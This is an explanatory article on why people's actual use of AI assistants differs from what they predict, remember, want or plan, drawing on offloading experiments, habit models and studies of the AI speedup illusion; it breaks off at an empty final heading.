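# The gap between how much people intend to rely on AI assistants and how much they do

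## What it means to rely on AI more than one intends

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs, built on large language models (LLMs), that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Users usually have some idea of how much they use these assistants and how much they would like to, but their actual use can differ from both. They may use an assistant more often than they predicted, remember, or want, or past a limit they had set for themselves. Such a gap can mean that the user has lost control of a habit, or that the tool turned out better than the user expected.

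### Four gaps

Take an analyst at a small charity who keeps an assistant open while she works. On Sunday she predicts that she will send it 25 requests in the coming week, and she sets herself a limit of 30. She sends 40. At the end of the week, before looking at any record, she puts the number at 30. Asked how many would have been ideal, she answers 28. Subtracting each of her figures from the 40 gives four gaps:

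- The forecast gap is actual use minus predicted use: 40 − 25 = 15.
- The awareness gap is actual use minus the use she believes she made: 40 − 30 = 10.
- The preference gap is actual use minus the use she would ideally make: 40 − 28 = 12.
- The follow-through gap is actual use minus the limit or plan she set: 40 − 30 = 10.

She remembers making 30 requests that week, so she believes she kept exactly to her limit and exceeded her ideal by only two. She actually exceeded her ideal by 12, and 10 of those come from miscounting. If she were asked in a survey whether she uses AI more than she would like, she would answer with the two in mind. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people a similar question, but only after showing each of them an analysis of their own chat history. If she saw such an analysis first, her answer should better reflect the full 12.

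The forecast gap of 15 requests also includes three that she wanted, because she predicted 25 but wanted 28.

None of the four can substitute for another. Everyone in the table below sends 40 requests, and everyone except the analyst has exactly one positive gap.

| User | Predicted (forecast gap) | Remembered (awareness gap) | Wanted (preference gap) | Limit (follow-through gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
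| The analyst | 25 (+15) | 30 (+10) | 28 (+12) | 30 (+10) |
| Finds the tool better than expected | 25 (+15) | 40 (0) | 45 (−5) | 50 (−10) |
| Loses count | 40 (0) | 30 (+10) | 40 (0) | 45 (−5) |
| Foresees the excess and dislikes it | 45 (−5) | 40 (0) | 28 (+12) | 40 (0) |
| Set a limit too low for the week | 40 (0) | 45 (−5) | 40 (0) | 30 (+10) |

The person who correctly predicts their excess use and dislikes it comes closest to the everyday idea of a bad habit, but a researcher who compared only predictions with behaviour would not detect a problem. The person who finds the tool better than expected has the largest forecast gap possible in this table, yet has no complaint about their use.

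Published studies do not always distinguish how much people expect to use AI from how much they want to use it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared actual use with a "predicted rate", but that rate came from asking people whether they would prefer to complete a task alone or with an AI model, so it reflects both their expectations and their wishes.

The unit used to measure reliance also affects the result. Requests are easy to count, but counting them gives equal weight to a request to fix a comma and a request to decide whether to resign. Cheng and colleagues sorted requests by kind and found that participants underestimated how often they asked to be told what to think or do, and overestimated how often they asked for help in working something out for themselves. Because such errors can offset each other, a person's estimate of their total requests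 can look accurate even when their estimate for each kind is wrong.

### Reliance, trust, overreliance, dependence and addiction

Reliance means using an assistant's help or output to do a task, make a judgment or reach a decision. It is a behaviour that an observer can in principle count, whereas trust is an attitude that guides reliance. The distinction goes back to work on industrial and aviation-style automation, above all Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). On their definition, a person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and stand to lose something.

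People can rely on an AI assistant without trusting it. An employee with an hour left before a deadline may paste in a draft from an assistant she thinks poorly of. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that *reliance without trust* is recognised in the literature, and according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), higher trust does not necessarily bring more reliance. People also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. So someone who reports little trust in AI may still use it often. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, concludes that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and records of behaviour to measuring reliance.

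In most research, overreliance is a mistake about quality. Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition, which is adopting an output that is wrong or delegating to a system when doing so is undesirable. *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024), a Microsoft review, describes the opposite as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *Brainrot* (2026), however, uses "overreliance" to cover handing over tasks at the expense of one's own abilities, whether or not the output is any good. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for using AI more often than necessary. This is closer to the analyst's case, but the definition doesn't specify who decides what is necessary.

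Dependence has at least two meanings. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 people who work in software, describes it as making a tool part of one's routine because it is useful, while mostly keeping control and usually being able to reverse the habit. A stricter meaning involves need. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), which covers one of several questionnaires for scoring dependence, distinguishes offloading tasks to an LLM from needing it for tasks one could once do alone. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) understood dependence in a similar way, as constant use, delegation, a feeling that their abilities were wasting away, and distress when the chatbot was unavailable.

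Unintended dependence is reliance that is higher than the user predicted, believes, wants or planned, and that the user finds hard to reduce. The analyst's figures show the four gaps but not whether she would find it hard to cut back. If she looks at her log, decides to send 28 requests the next week and does so without much trouble, she had all four gaps but was not dependent.

Addiction is a stronger claim still. De Souza Santos and colleagues reserve the term for compulsive use that continues despite harm, with impaired control and sometimes withdrawal symptoms, and note that researchers still dispute whether it applies to AI systems. Without settling that dispute, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) distinguishes research on reliance, which examines whether a person rightly accepts or rejects an output, from research on problematic use, which examines whether the person can regulate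 their engagement with the system.

### Correct answers, unwanted use

Since overreliance is the concept with the longest record of measurement, it would be convenient if the usual tests for it also detected use beyond what people intend. They do not. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three ways in which researchers judge acceptance of AI suggestions to be excessive:

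1. People accept suggestions more often than the system is right.
2. People accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones.
3. People accept wrong suggestions in cases where they would have been right alone more often than they accept right suggestions in cases where they would at first have been wrong.

By the first test, a person relies too much on a system that is right 80% of the time if they accept 95% of its suggestions.

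If all 40 answers the analyst received were correct and she used every one, her acceptance rate would match the system's accuracy at 100%, and she would pass the first test. She would also pass the other two, because she had no wrong suggestions to accept. Her gaps would still be 15, 10, 12 and 10. She would pass even with 400 requests, because all three tests concern only what a person does with the answers. Conversely, a colleague who sends exactly as many requests as he predicted, remembers, wants and planned has no gap of any kind, but he has overrelied if he copies five wrong figures into a report. Better models would give him fewer wrong figures to copy, but they would not by themselves bring the analyst's use closer to what she wants.

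Many requests have no correct answer to check against. Whether to leave a partner or set a boundary with a parent, for example, depends on the person's values and circumstances. Cheng and colleagues argue that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is much less clear for such personal questions than for coding or factual ones.

Measuring use without asking what people want can also mislead, because people can rely heavily on an assistant and be content to. The rating guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, includes the rule that "extensive use does not equal dependency" and directs raters to look for distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable. A smartphone study illustrates how much this distinction can matter. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) interrupted 37 Android users during phone sessions to ask whether they should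 stop or continue, then recorded how long they went on. People continued for more than five minutes in 51% of 5,772 sessions, but they did so after leaning towards stopping in only 15% of all sessions. Most of the longer sessions therefore did not go against the participants' stated wishes, even though all of them had said they were interested in cutting excessive phone use.

### What a stated intention is worth

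Three of the four gaps compare reliance with what users say they predict, want or plan, which is weaker evidence than a log of requests. In technology-acceptance research, which tries to forecast who will take up a new tool, an intention is a conscious plan to do something specific in the future. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) describes how the field treats intention as a key indicator of actual use. But many users of AI assistants have never made such a plan, and when asked for a number, they come up with one on the spot.

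People can also be wrong about why they want AI help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose between emails they would want AI help drafting. Participants ranked urgency as their top reason, but their choices tracked how much effort the emails would take to write and showed no relation to urgency. People who misjudge why they ask for help will have trouble predicting how often they will ask. Habit, convenience and mistaken beliefs about time saved could also explain why people's forecasts differ from their actual use.

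People may also intend to finish a task rather than to use an assistant a certain amount. Zheng and Choe found in interviews that people who said they wanted to continue typically meant until they finished what they were doing, not for a particular number of minutes. The analyst may likewise have planned to get help with one grant application, guessed that this would take 25 requests, and found that it took 40. If so, she kept to her plan as she understood it, and the gap came from underestimating how many requests it would take.

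The desire for social approval also distorts answers. When Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas surveyed students, about 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* Other students attributed the difference to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. The broadcaster KQED noted that students may also overestimate their peers' use. Without usage logs, nobody can say how much of the 30-point difference each explanation accounts for. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas agreed that people in workplaces that encourage AI might instead overstate their use.

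These pressures distort the measured gaps. If the analyst knows she sent 40 requests but reports 30, a researcher will record an awareness gap of 10 where there is none. If she is content with 40 but says 28 would be ideal because 40 sounds lazy, the researcher will record a preference gap she doesn't have. In an office where managers praise AI use, she might name 50 as her ideal and appear to use AI less than she wants to.

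The gap is hardest to interpret when the intention changes. Suppose that after a month the analyst still sends 40 requests a week but now says that 40 is about right. Her preference gap has fallen from 12 to zero, though her behaviour has not changed. She may have learned what the assistant is good for and revised a novice's guess. Or she may have tried to cut down, failed, and adjusted her ideal to match. Her answer would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would also want to know whether she still endorses the 40 after seeing an itemised record, and whether she can use the assistant less when she has a reason to.

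*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, uses a standard of this kind. Reliance is acceptable under it if the person "would endorse on reflection" that form of reliance. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Unlike a comparison with last month's forecast, this standard allows for good reasons to change one's mind. It is also much harder to observe, and a company that sells the assistant has an interest in a generous reading of it.

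### Using AI less than planned

All four differences can be negative. Of the 52 people in the study by Cheng and colleagues, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. The researchers recruited people who already used an assistant regularly for personal matters, so these proportions don't represent the wider public, where reluctant or occasional users are presumably more common. *Beyond Training* (2025) reports that some workers with access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, saw large benefits in it and believed they were severely underusing it.

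In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when others would see them using AI, and they performed worse as a result. Such workers may well use AI less than they privately think best.

Doing less than one intended can also be harmless. When phone users in Zheng and Choe's study said they wanted to continue but stopped almost at once, it was usually because they had finished the task or been interrupted, in one case by a dog that needed to go out.

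Shortfalls can offset excess use in an average. If one employee sends 12 more requests than she wants to and another sends 12 fewer, their mean preference gap is zero, even though neither uses AI the amount they want to.

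## Why people may use help more than they planned

Most theories about why people use a tool more than they planned come from research on reminders, search engines and social media. Psychologists have mainly studied how people choose between doing a mental task themselves and getting help with it, while economists have studied why people do things they had earlier wanted to avoid. Both fields describe causes that could also lead people to use AI more than they intend.

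### Weighing effort against help

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder. Their explanation of when people offload centres on metacognition, a person's knowledge and judgment of their own mental abilities.

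On the cost-benefit account, people get help when the drawbacks of doing a task alone outweigh those of getting help. Setting a reminder, for example, takes time and effort but makes the person less likely to forget. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of this research, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) point out that setting a reminder for everything, including going to work, eating and sleeping, would take too much time and effort. So people have to keep deciding which reminders are worth setting, which means guessing how likely they are to forget.

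Mental effort is also one of the drawbacks. According to one theory in the review, effort feels unpleasant because the mental processes behind it can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task leaves less capacity for others. Phone alerts don't compete with each other in this way.

People use reminders more when remembering is harder. In an online experiment, Sam Gilbert asked participants to drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, with exceptions to remember, such as taking number 3 to the top. They could set a reminder by moving circle 3 next to the top edge at the start, much as someone leaves a parcel by the front door. Participants set more reminders when they had three exceptions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. People who had to rely on memory also made more mistakes under these conditions.

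On this account, people can use more help than they planned because they misjudged the effort involved, or because it changed between the plan and the task. The analyst predicted on Sunday that she would send 25 requests, before she was facing a half-finished budget at the end of a long day.

### The optimal reminders task

To show that people offload too much, a researcher needs to know how much offloading is optimal. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines the optimum as using a tool "as often as necessary but as seldom as possible". In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) made this optimum measurable by having people give up points to use reminders.

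Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, used a version with 25 circles per trial, ten of which had to go to a side of the box other than the bottom. A colour showed which side, but it faded after two seconds. On some trials, participants chose whether to rely on memory or use reminders. Each correct circle earned 10 points with memory and between 1 and 9 points with reminders, depending on the trial. On other trials, the researchers dictated the method, which let them measure each person's accuracy with and without reminders.

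Those two accuracies determine when a person should switch to reminders:

optimal switching point = 10 × accuracy unaided ÷ accuracy with reminders

At this number of points, both methods earn the same on average. Someone who gets 55% of the circles right from memory and 100% with reminders should switch at 5.5 points, because memory earns them an average of 5.5 points per circle. Memory is therefore the better choice if reminders pay 5 points, and reminders are better if they pay 6.

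The researchers then estimate each person's actual switching point from their choices. The *reminder bias* is the optimal switching point minus the actual one, and a positive value means the person uses too many reminders.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, report results for 82 people who received no training. On average, they got 65.1% of the circles right from memory and 97.0% with reminders. With these averages, the formula gives 10 × 0.651 ÷ 0.970, or about 6.7 points. The average of their individual optimal points was almost the same, at 6.66. They actually switched at 5.06, a bias of 1.60 points. A person with these average accuracies who accepts reminders at 6 points earns about 5.8 points per circle, instead of the 6.5 they would earn from memory.

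In Engeler and Gilbert's untrained group, the bias was 1.16 points. In the 2020 experiments, people showed a bias even when they had a financial incentive to choose well, and each person's bias was stable over time. But not everyone overuses reminders. In one study covered by the 2022 review, older adults set more reminders than younger ones but showed no significant bias, because their memories were worse and they needed the help. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* links compulsive traits to setting fewer reminders.

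#### Low confidence and dislike of effort

Part of the bias comes from people underrating their own memory. Engeler and Gilbert's untrained participants got about 15 percentage points more circles right from memory than they expected, and those who underrated themselves most tended to have the largest bias. Ngai and Gilbert warn against relying on that kind of correlation, because both measures depend on the same accuracy score. Using an analysis that avoids this problem, they still found that less confident people in their untrained group were more willing to use reminders than their accuracy justified.

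In the third of the 2020 experiments, the researchers changed people's confidence without changing their ability. They gave some participants easier practice than others, and described the same level of performance as excellent to some and as leaving room for improvement to others. Participants who became more confident used fewer reminders. In another of the experiments, telling people which method was likely to earn more points eliminated the bias.

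Low confidence can't be the whole explanation. Participants who had both easy practice and praise became overconfident, yet they still used too many reminders. Engeler and Gilbert had one group predict their accuracy before each of nine practice trials and then told them how far off they were. This made their judgments accurate, but their bias toward reminders was 1.64 points, no smaller than that of the untrained group. Ngai and Gilbert reduced the bias from 1.60 points to 0.81 with five rounds of similar feedback, but unlike Engeler and Gilbert, they also paid a bonus to participants who scored in the top half.

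When Chhavi Sachdeva and Sam Gilbert paid participants according to their performance, their bias towards using reminders shrank but did not disappear. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort but no information about how good their memory is, so Gilbert and colleagues take the result as evidence that people had been using reminders partly to avoid mental effort. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people may also prefer steadier results, even if the average is lower, or want to avoid looking stupid.

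None of these experiments measured a gap between intention and behaviour, because the researchers compared people's choices with the best score available to them, not with how many reminders they had planned to use. Low confidence could lead to excessive use without such a gap, because someone who thinks she writes poor emails will expect to ask for help and then do so. Dislike of effort is more likely to produce a gap, since people feel the effort while they work and may give it too little weight when they predict how much help they will use.

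The excess also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. In the 2020 experiments, people forgot roughly 45% of items when they relied on memory and roughly 5% when they used reminders. Gilbert and colleagues argue that someone who avoids reminders to keep their memory in shape may be giving up a very effective aid.

### Staying with the last method

People also tend to repeat whichever method they used last. In an experiment by Chiara Scarampi and Sam Gilbert, participants who had been required to use either reminders or their own memory tended to stay with that method once they could choose freely. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that using reminders did not worsen people's unaided memory soon afterwards, so people can come to prefer a tool without first losing the ability it replaces.

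UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes three experiments with internet search in which Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin found a similar pattern. One group had to answer hard trivia questions from memory, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution, and another had to look up the answers. Both groups then received easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could use Google if they wanted.

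People who had searched for the first answers were more likely to search for the later ones, even when they had to get up from a sofa and use a slow, old iPod touch to do it. According to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, 30% of the earlier searchers did not try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory. Some of them might have looked up everything anyway, so that figure does not measure the size of the effect.

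Participants gave more accurate answers when they searched than when they didn't, so the earlier searchers were not necessarily choosing badly. If the goal was accuracy, the people who kept relying on memory may have chosen worse.

If the analyst gets help with a difficult funding table in the morning, she may become more likely to ask for help with a thank-you note that she had expected to write alone. A forecast that treats each task separately will miss this effect. Yu and colleagues found this kind of carryover within a single session of chatbot use, but an effect on the next few questions does not show that people form a habit that lasts for weeks.

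### Temptation and habit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) presents an economic model of use over longer periods. It combines habit, in which using something now makes a person use it more later, with a self-control problem, in which people give in to a temptation they would rather resist. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people who tried to resist watching television or checking social media reported failing 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking.

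A simplified version of the model needs two equations:

use this week = intended use + temptation + habit strength × stock of past use

stock next week = share that carries over × (stock this week + use this week)

The stock is a running total of past use in which older use counts for less. Intended use here means what the person would choose without temptation or habit.

Suppose that a new user of social media has an intended use of 80 minutes a day and that temptation adds 40. Habit strength is 0.2, and half the stock carries over each week. Suppose also that she foresees only 30 of the 40 minutes of temptation and doesn't think about habit at all, so she always predicts 110 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts of the model interact:

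| Week | Stock of past use | Actual use (minutes a day) | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 + 40 + 0 = 120 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 + 40 + 12 = 132 | 22 |
| 3 | 96 | 80 + 40 + 19 = 139 | 29 |
| 4 | 118 | 80 + 40 + 24 = 144 | 34 |
| Eventually | 150 | 80 + 40 + 30 = 150 | 40 |

In the first week, a user relies on the assistant more than she predicted only because she didn't foresee how tempting it would be. After that, the gap between her prediction and her actual use grows because of habit, even though the temptation stays the same.

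Without temptation, she would settle at 100 minutes a day, the 80 she intends plus 20 from habit. Temptation raises this to 150. It adds 40 minutes directly and another 10 because giving in this week strengthens the habit in later weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe habit as compounding self-control problems in this way. If 100 minutes is her ideal, her preference gap is 50 minutes.

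The model also implies a way to test for each cause. Suppose she has settled at 150 minutes a day, and someone then pays her to stay at 70 for one week. After the payments stop, her predicted use is 142 minutes a day in the first week, 145 in the second and 147 in the third. It stays lower for a while because the week of restraint reduced her stock. If habit played no part, her use would return to 150 as soon as the payments ended.

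Researchers can test for temptation by offering people a limit on their own future use of AI assistants, since only people who expect to give in have a reason to accept it.

Allcott and colleagues ran both tests in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, according to *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, their policy brief on the experiment. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit. Letting people set limits on their future screen time reduced their use substantially, which is evidence of self-control problems. Other results suggested that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their lack of self-control.

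Allcott and colleagues fitted their model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends 150 minutes a day on it, that would be about 47 minutes. The estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, because nobody can directly observe how much a person would use social media with perfect self-control.

This estimate does not cover AI, since the experiment took place two years before the release of ChatGPT and concerned services that people use largely for entertainment. A feed also keeps showing new material, whereas an assistant usually responds only when asked. The share of AI use that comes from self-control problems could be much smaller than 31%, or larger among people who use chatbots for company.

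### Rival explanations

People may also use AI more than they planned because it proved useful, because their tasks changed, because their workplace expects it, or because they wrongly believe it saves time. These explanations lead to different expectations about whether users will regret their use, whether they will want limits, and what they will do after a break:

| Explanation | Regret | Wish for limits | Use after a break |
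|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation and habit | Yes | Yes, if users expect to give in | Lower at first, then rising again |
| The tool proved useful | No | No | Back to the old level at once |
| The tasks changed | Little, and mostly about the workload | No | Depends on the tasks |
| Workplace pressure | Often | For changes at work, not personal limits | Back to the old level at work |
| Mistaken belief about saved time | Only after learning the true times | No | Back to the old level, unless something corrects the belief |

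#### The tool proved useful

New users have little to base a forecast on, and some use an assistant more than they planned because it is better than they expected. They can have a forecast gap without a preference gap. If so, they should turn down a limit on their use, or even pay to avoid one, and a break should not make them forget what they learned. Their forecasts should also become more accurate with experience, whereas users who fail to account for temptation could keep underestimating their use.

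#### The tasks changed

The analyst will ask for help more often in a week with two unexpected grant applications than in a quiet one, even if she is no more inclined to ask for help with any given task. In the circle experiment, people likewise set more reminders when they had more to remember or faced interruptions. If extra work is the reason she uses help more than she planned, the number of requests should rise and fall with her workload, while the share of similar tasks on which she asks for help stays about the same. After a break, her use would depend on the work waiting for her.

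#### Workplace pressure

An employer may require staff to use AI, or set deadlines that they can meet only with its help. Employees who would rather write their own reports could have a large preference gap and real regret, just as people who lack self-control could. But a lock on the assistant would not help them, because they would miss their deadlines. They would want the deadlines or the rules to change. Their use should fall on holiday and return to its old level on their first day back, and it should stay low if they move to a job without such demands. Pressure can also reduce use, as it did among the workers who relied less on AI when others could see them using it.

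#### Mistaken beliefs about saved time

Yu and colleagues asked one group of people to predict how long short, simple tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and timed another group doing them. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved the second group only 7.5. People who believe they are saving nearly a minute have no reason to regret using the chatbot or to want a limit. Once they learn the true figure, those who used it only to save time should stop without needing a limit.

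A break from the chatbot might not correct people's belief about how much time it saves. They predicted the time for unaided work fairly well, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they expected the chatbot to cut it to 43 seconds when the real figure was 86. They would learn more by timing themselves with the chatbot than by working alone for a week. However, they also overestimated how hard the tasks would be without help, and a break could correct that belief and leave their use lower afterwards.

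#### Limits of these tests

A person who doesn't want limits may still have a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of such problems, and someone who doesn't expect to give in to temptation won't ask for a limit. People may also want to change something that a time limit can't address. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. Someone who wants AI to give feedback on her drafts, not write them, might also not want a cap on requests.

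People who quickly return to an AI assistant after a break may do so because it is useful, or because their skills have faded and they now find the work hard to do alone.

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. The analyst may have learned that the assistant is good at budget tables and then started using it for thank-you notes out of habit. If so, she might be glad of the help with the tables but wish she still wrote the notes herself.

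## Experiments comparing predicted with actual AI use

In three preregistered studies, Yu and colleagues tested people's expectations about using AI. They recruited 2,691 participants, broadly representative of US adults, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Few people would need help with the tasks, which were of 12 types, each with an easy and a harder version. For example, the easy arithmetic task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. Other tasks included naming one Olympic medallist or five, and reviewing a water bottle in one sentence or five. All 24 took less than five minutes without AI.

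### How often people used a chatbot

In Study 1, 498 people did four tasks each. A chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o was below the answer box, and participants could use or ignore it. The researchers counted a task as AI-assisted if the participant sent at least one prompt. A separate group read descriptions of the tasks and chose between working alone and getting help from AI.

| Tasks | Chose AI in advance | Used AI | Difference |
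|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% | 14 points |
| Easy | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Harder | 46% | 57% | 11 points |

On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people chose AI in advance, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. One of these tasks was to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday. When tasks were tested individually, the difference was statistically significant for eight of the 12 easy tasks but only three of the harder ones.

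Of the participants, 17.5% used AI for all four tasks and 20.7% used it for none. When the researchers excluded both groups, the gap remained but was no longer clearly larger on easy tasks. People who use a chatbot for everything may therefore account for much of the extra gap on easy tasks.

Yu and colleagues measured predicted and actual use in different people, because someone who has just said she would work alone might do so to be consistent. Both groups resembled the US adult population, so it is fair to compare their averages. But averages can't show how many individuals would have been wrong about themselves. Suppose 100 people face the same task, and 33 say they would use AI but 47 do. It could be that 14 people switched to AI and the rest did as they had said, or that 30 switched to AI and 16 switched away from it, making 46 people wrong.

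A bigger problem is that the researchers asked people which method they would prefer, so the 14 points could be a forecast gap, a preference gap or both. Nobody had to estimate how often they had used the chatbot, so the 14 points are not an awareness gap, and the researchers' summary, "People do not realize how much they use AI on simple tasks", goes further than their data.

AI use also meant different things for the two groups. If a participant worked out that 27 + 56 is 83 and then asked the chatbot to confirm it, the study counted her as using AI, although she might have said she worked independently. Some participants used the chatbot to check an answer or out of curiosity, and one wrote her own summary of a story before asking for comments on it. Cases like these widen the gap, but the study doesn't show by how much.

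Finally, the people who did the tasks had a chatbot on the same page, whereas the others only imagined getting help from "an AI model". One participant in Study 3 wrote, "I used AI because it was there." People might ask a chatbot that is already open a question they would never open an app to ask, such as what day comes after Tuesday. The result is therefore more relevant to assistants built into email or word-processing software than to those people have to open separately. The participants were also paid online workers with little personal stake in the answers, so they may have been more willing to hand over a task than they would be at home.

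### How much time and effort people expected to save

People might use a chatbot for simple tasks because they overestimate how much time or effort it saves. In Study 2, 600 people made predictions about the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned a second sample of 1,001 people, 307 of whom were also in the first, to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot, which they had to prompt at least once. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on a version of NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

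| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Two inequalities define what the researchers call efficiency-gain illusions. The first is the *speedup illusion*:

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

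The second, the *offloading illusion*, has the same form but uses effort:

predicted effort alone − predicted effort with AI > actual effort alone − actual effort with AI

On average, people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them. They got about 13% of the time saving they expected and about 69% of the effort saving. They overestimated the time saving because they expected to finish faster with AI than they did, and the effort saving because they thought the tasks would be harder to do alone than they were.

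The optimism about time was specific to AI. Some of the 600 people made predictions about help from a highly intelligent fellow participant instead, and they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

The researchers broke the time spent with AI into three parts:

time with AI = writing the prompt + waiting for the model + reading and using the answer

Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and the researchers report 37.6 seconds for processing the response. These figures add up to the full 86 seconds, so the second must include the wait for the model. Even if the model answered instantly, more than half of the time would remain. People who copied the instructions into the chat window took 66 seconds in total, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompts.

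On easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, at 70.2 seconds instead of 60.2. It saved 7.5 seconds on average across all tasks, so it must have saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. It cut 89 seconds from the five-sentence review but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make. So whether using AI was a mistake depended on the task, even among tasks that take a minute or two.

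AI reduced effort in Study 2, where its use was randomly assigned. In Study 1, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99), which Yu and colleagues took to mean that AI had not made the tasks easier. But those participants had chosen whether to use it, and the researchers found in Study 3 that people are more likely to ask for help when they find a task difficult. The Study 2 result is therefore more reliable, and it suggests that people who use a chatbot to avoid thinking mostly get the reduction in effort they expect, even if they are wrong about the time.

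*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same pattern among 1,237 people. They too accurately predicted how long they would take without help, and showed no similar bias about help from another person. The design is so close to Study 2's that it is safer not to treat the paper as independent confirmation.

### Carryover from one task to the next

If people overestimate the time AI saves because they have little experience with it, using it should make their estimates more accurate. In Study 3, some of the 592 participants did two tasks with an AI chatbot, others did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

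Participants who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone used AI about as often as the control group, so the gap arose because using AI raised later use, not because working alone lowered it. These participants stayed with the method they had just used, as did the people who kept searching the internet after looking up trivia answers.

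The researchers assigned the first method at random, so it must have caused the difference, but it could have done so in several ways. Participants who had to use the chatbot learned how its window worked. They may also have concluded that the researchers wanted them to use it, or at least didn't mind. One explained that she was "already using the chatbot".

People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI strengthens the belief that it saves time, and the belief leads to more use. However, participants gave this rating after finishing the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Those who had started alone also had more direct experience of how quickly they could do such tasks. A feedback loop would also have to repeat, but the experiment followed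 people through only four short tasks in a single session.

Experience with an AI tool can also make people less willing to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because a bid affects whether people buy but not what they pay, they do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

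Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They bid less than that, especially when the tool had done well, perhaps because they had to write their own prompts. In Study 2, by contrast, the researchers rejected only 2.3% of the AI-assisted answers as wrong or poor. Carryover may therefore depend on the chatbot getting the first tasks right.

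Yu and colleagues' best-supported conclusion is the speedup illusion, at least for short tasks in a chat window. Carryover occurs within a session, but its cause is uncertain. People who had a chatbot in front of them also used it more than similar people said they would prefer to. The studies do not establish that individuals fail to notice how much they use AI, or that a habit builds over time.

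### Software developers who expected to work faster

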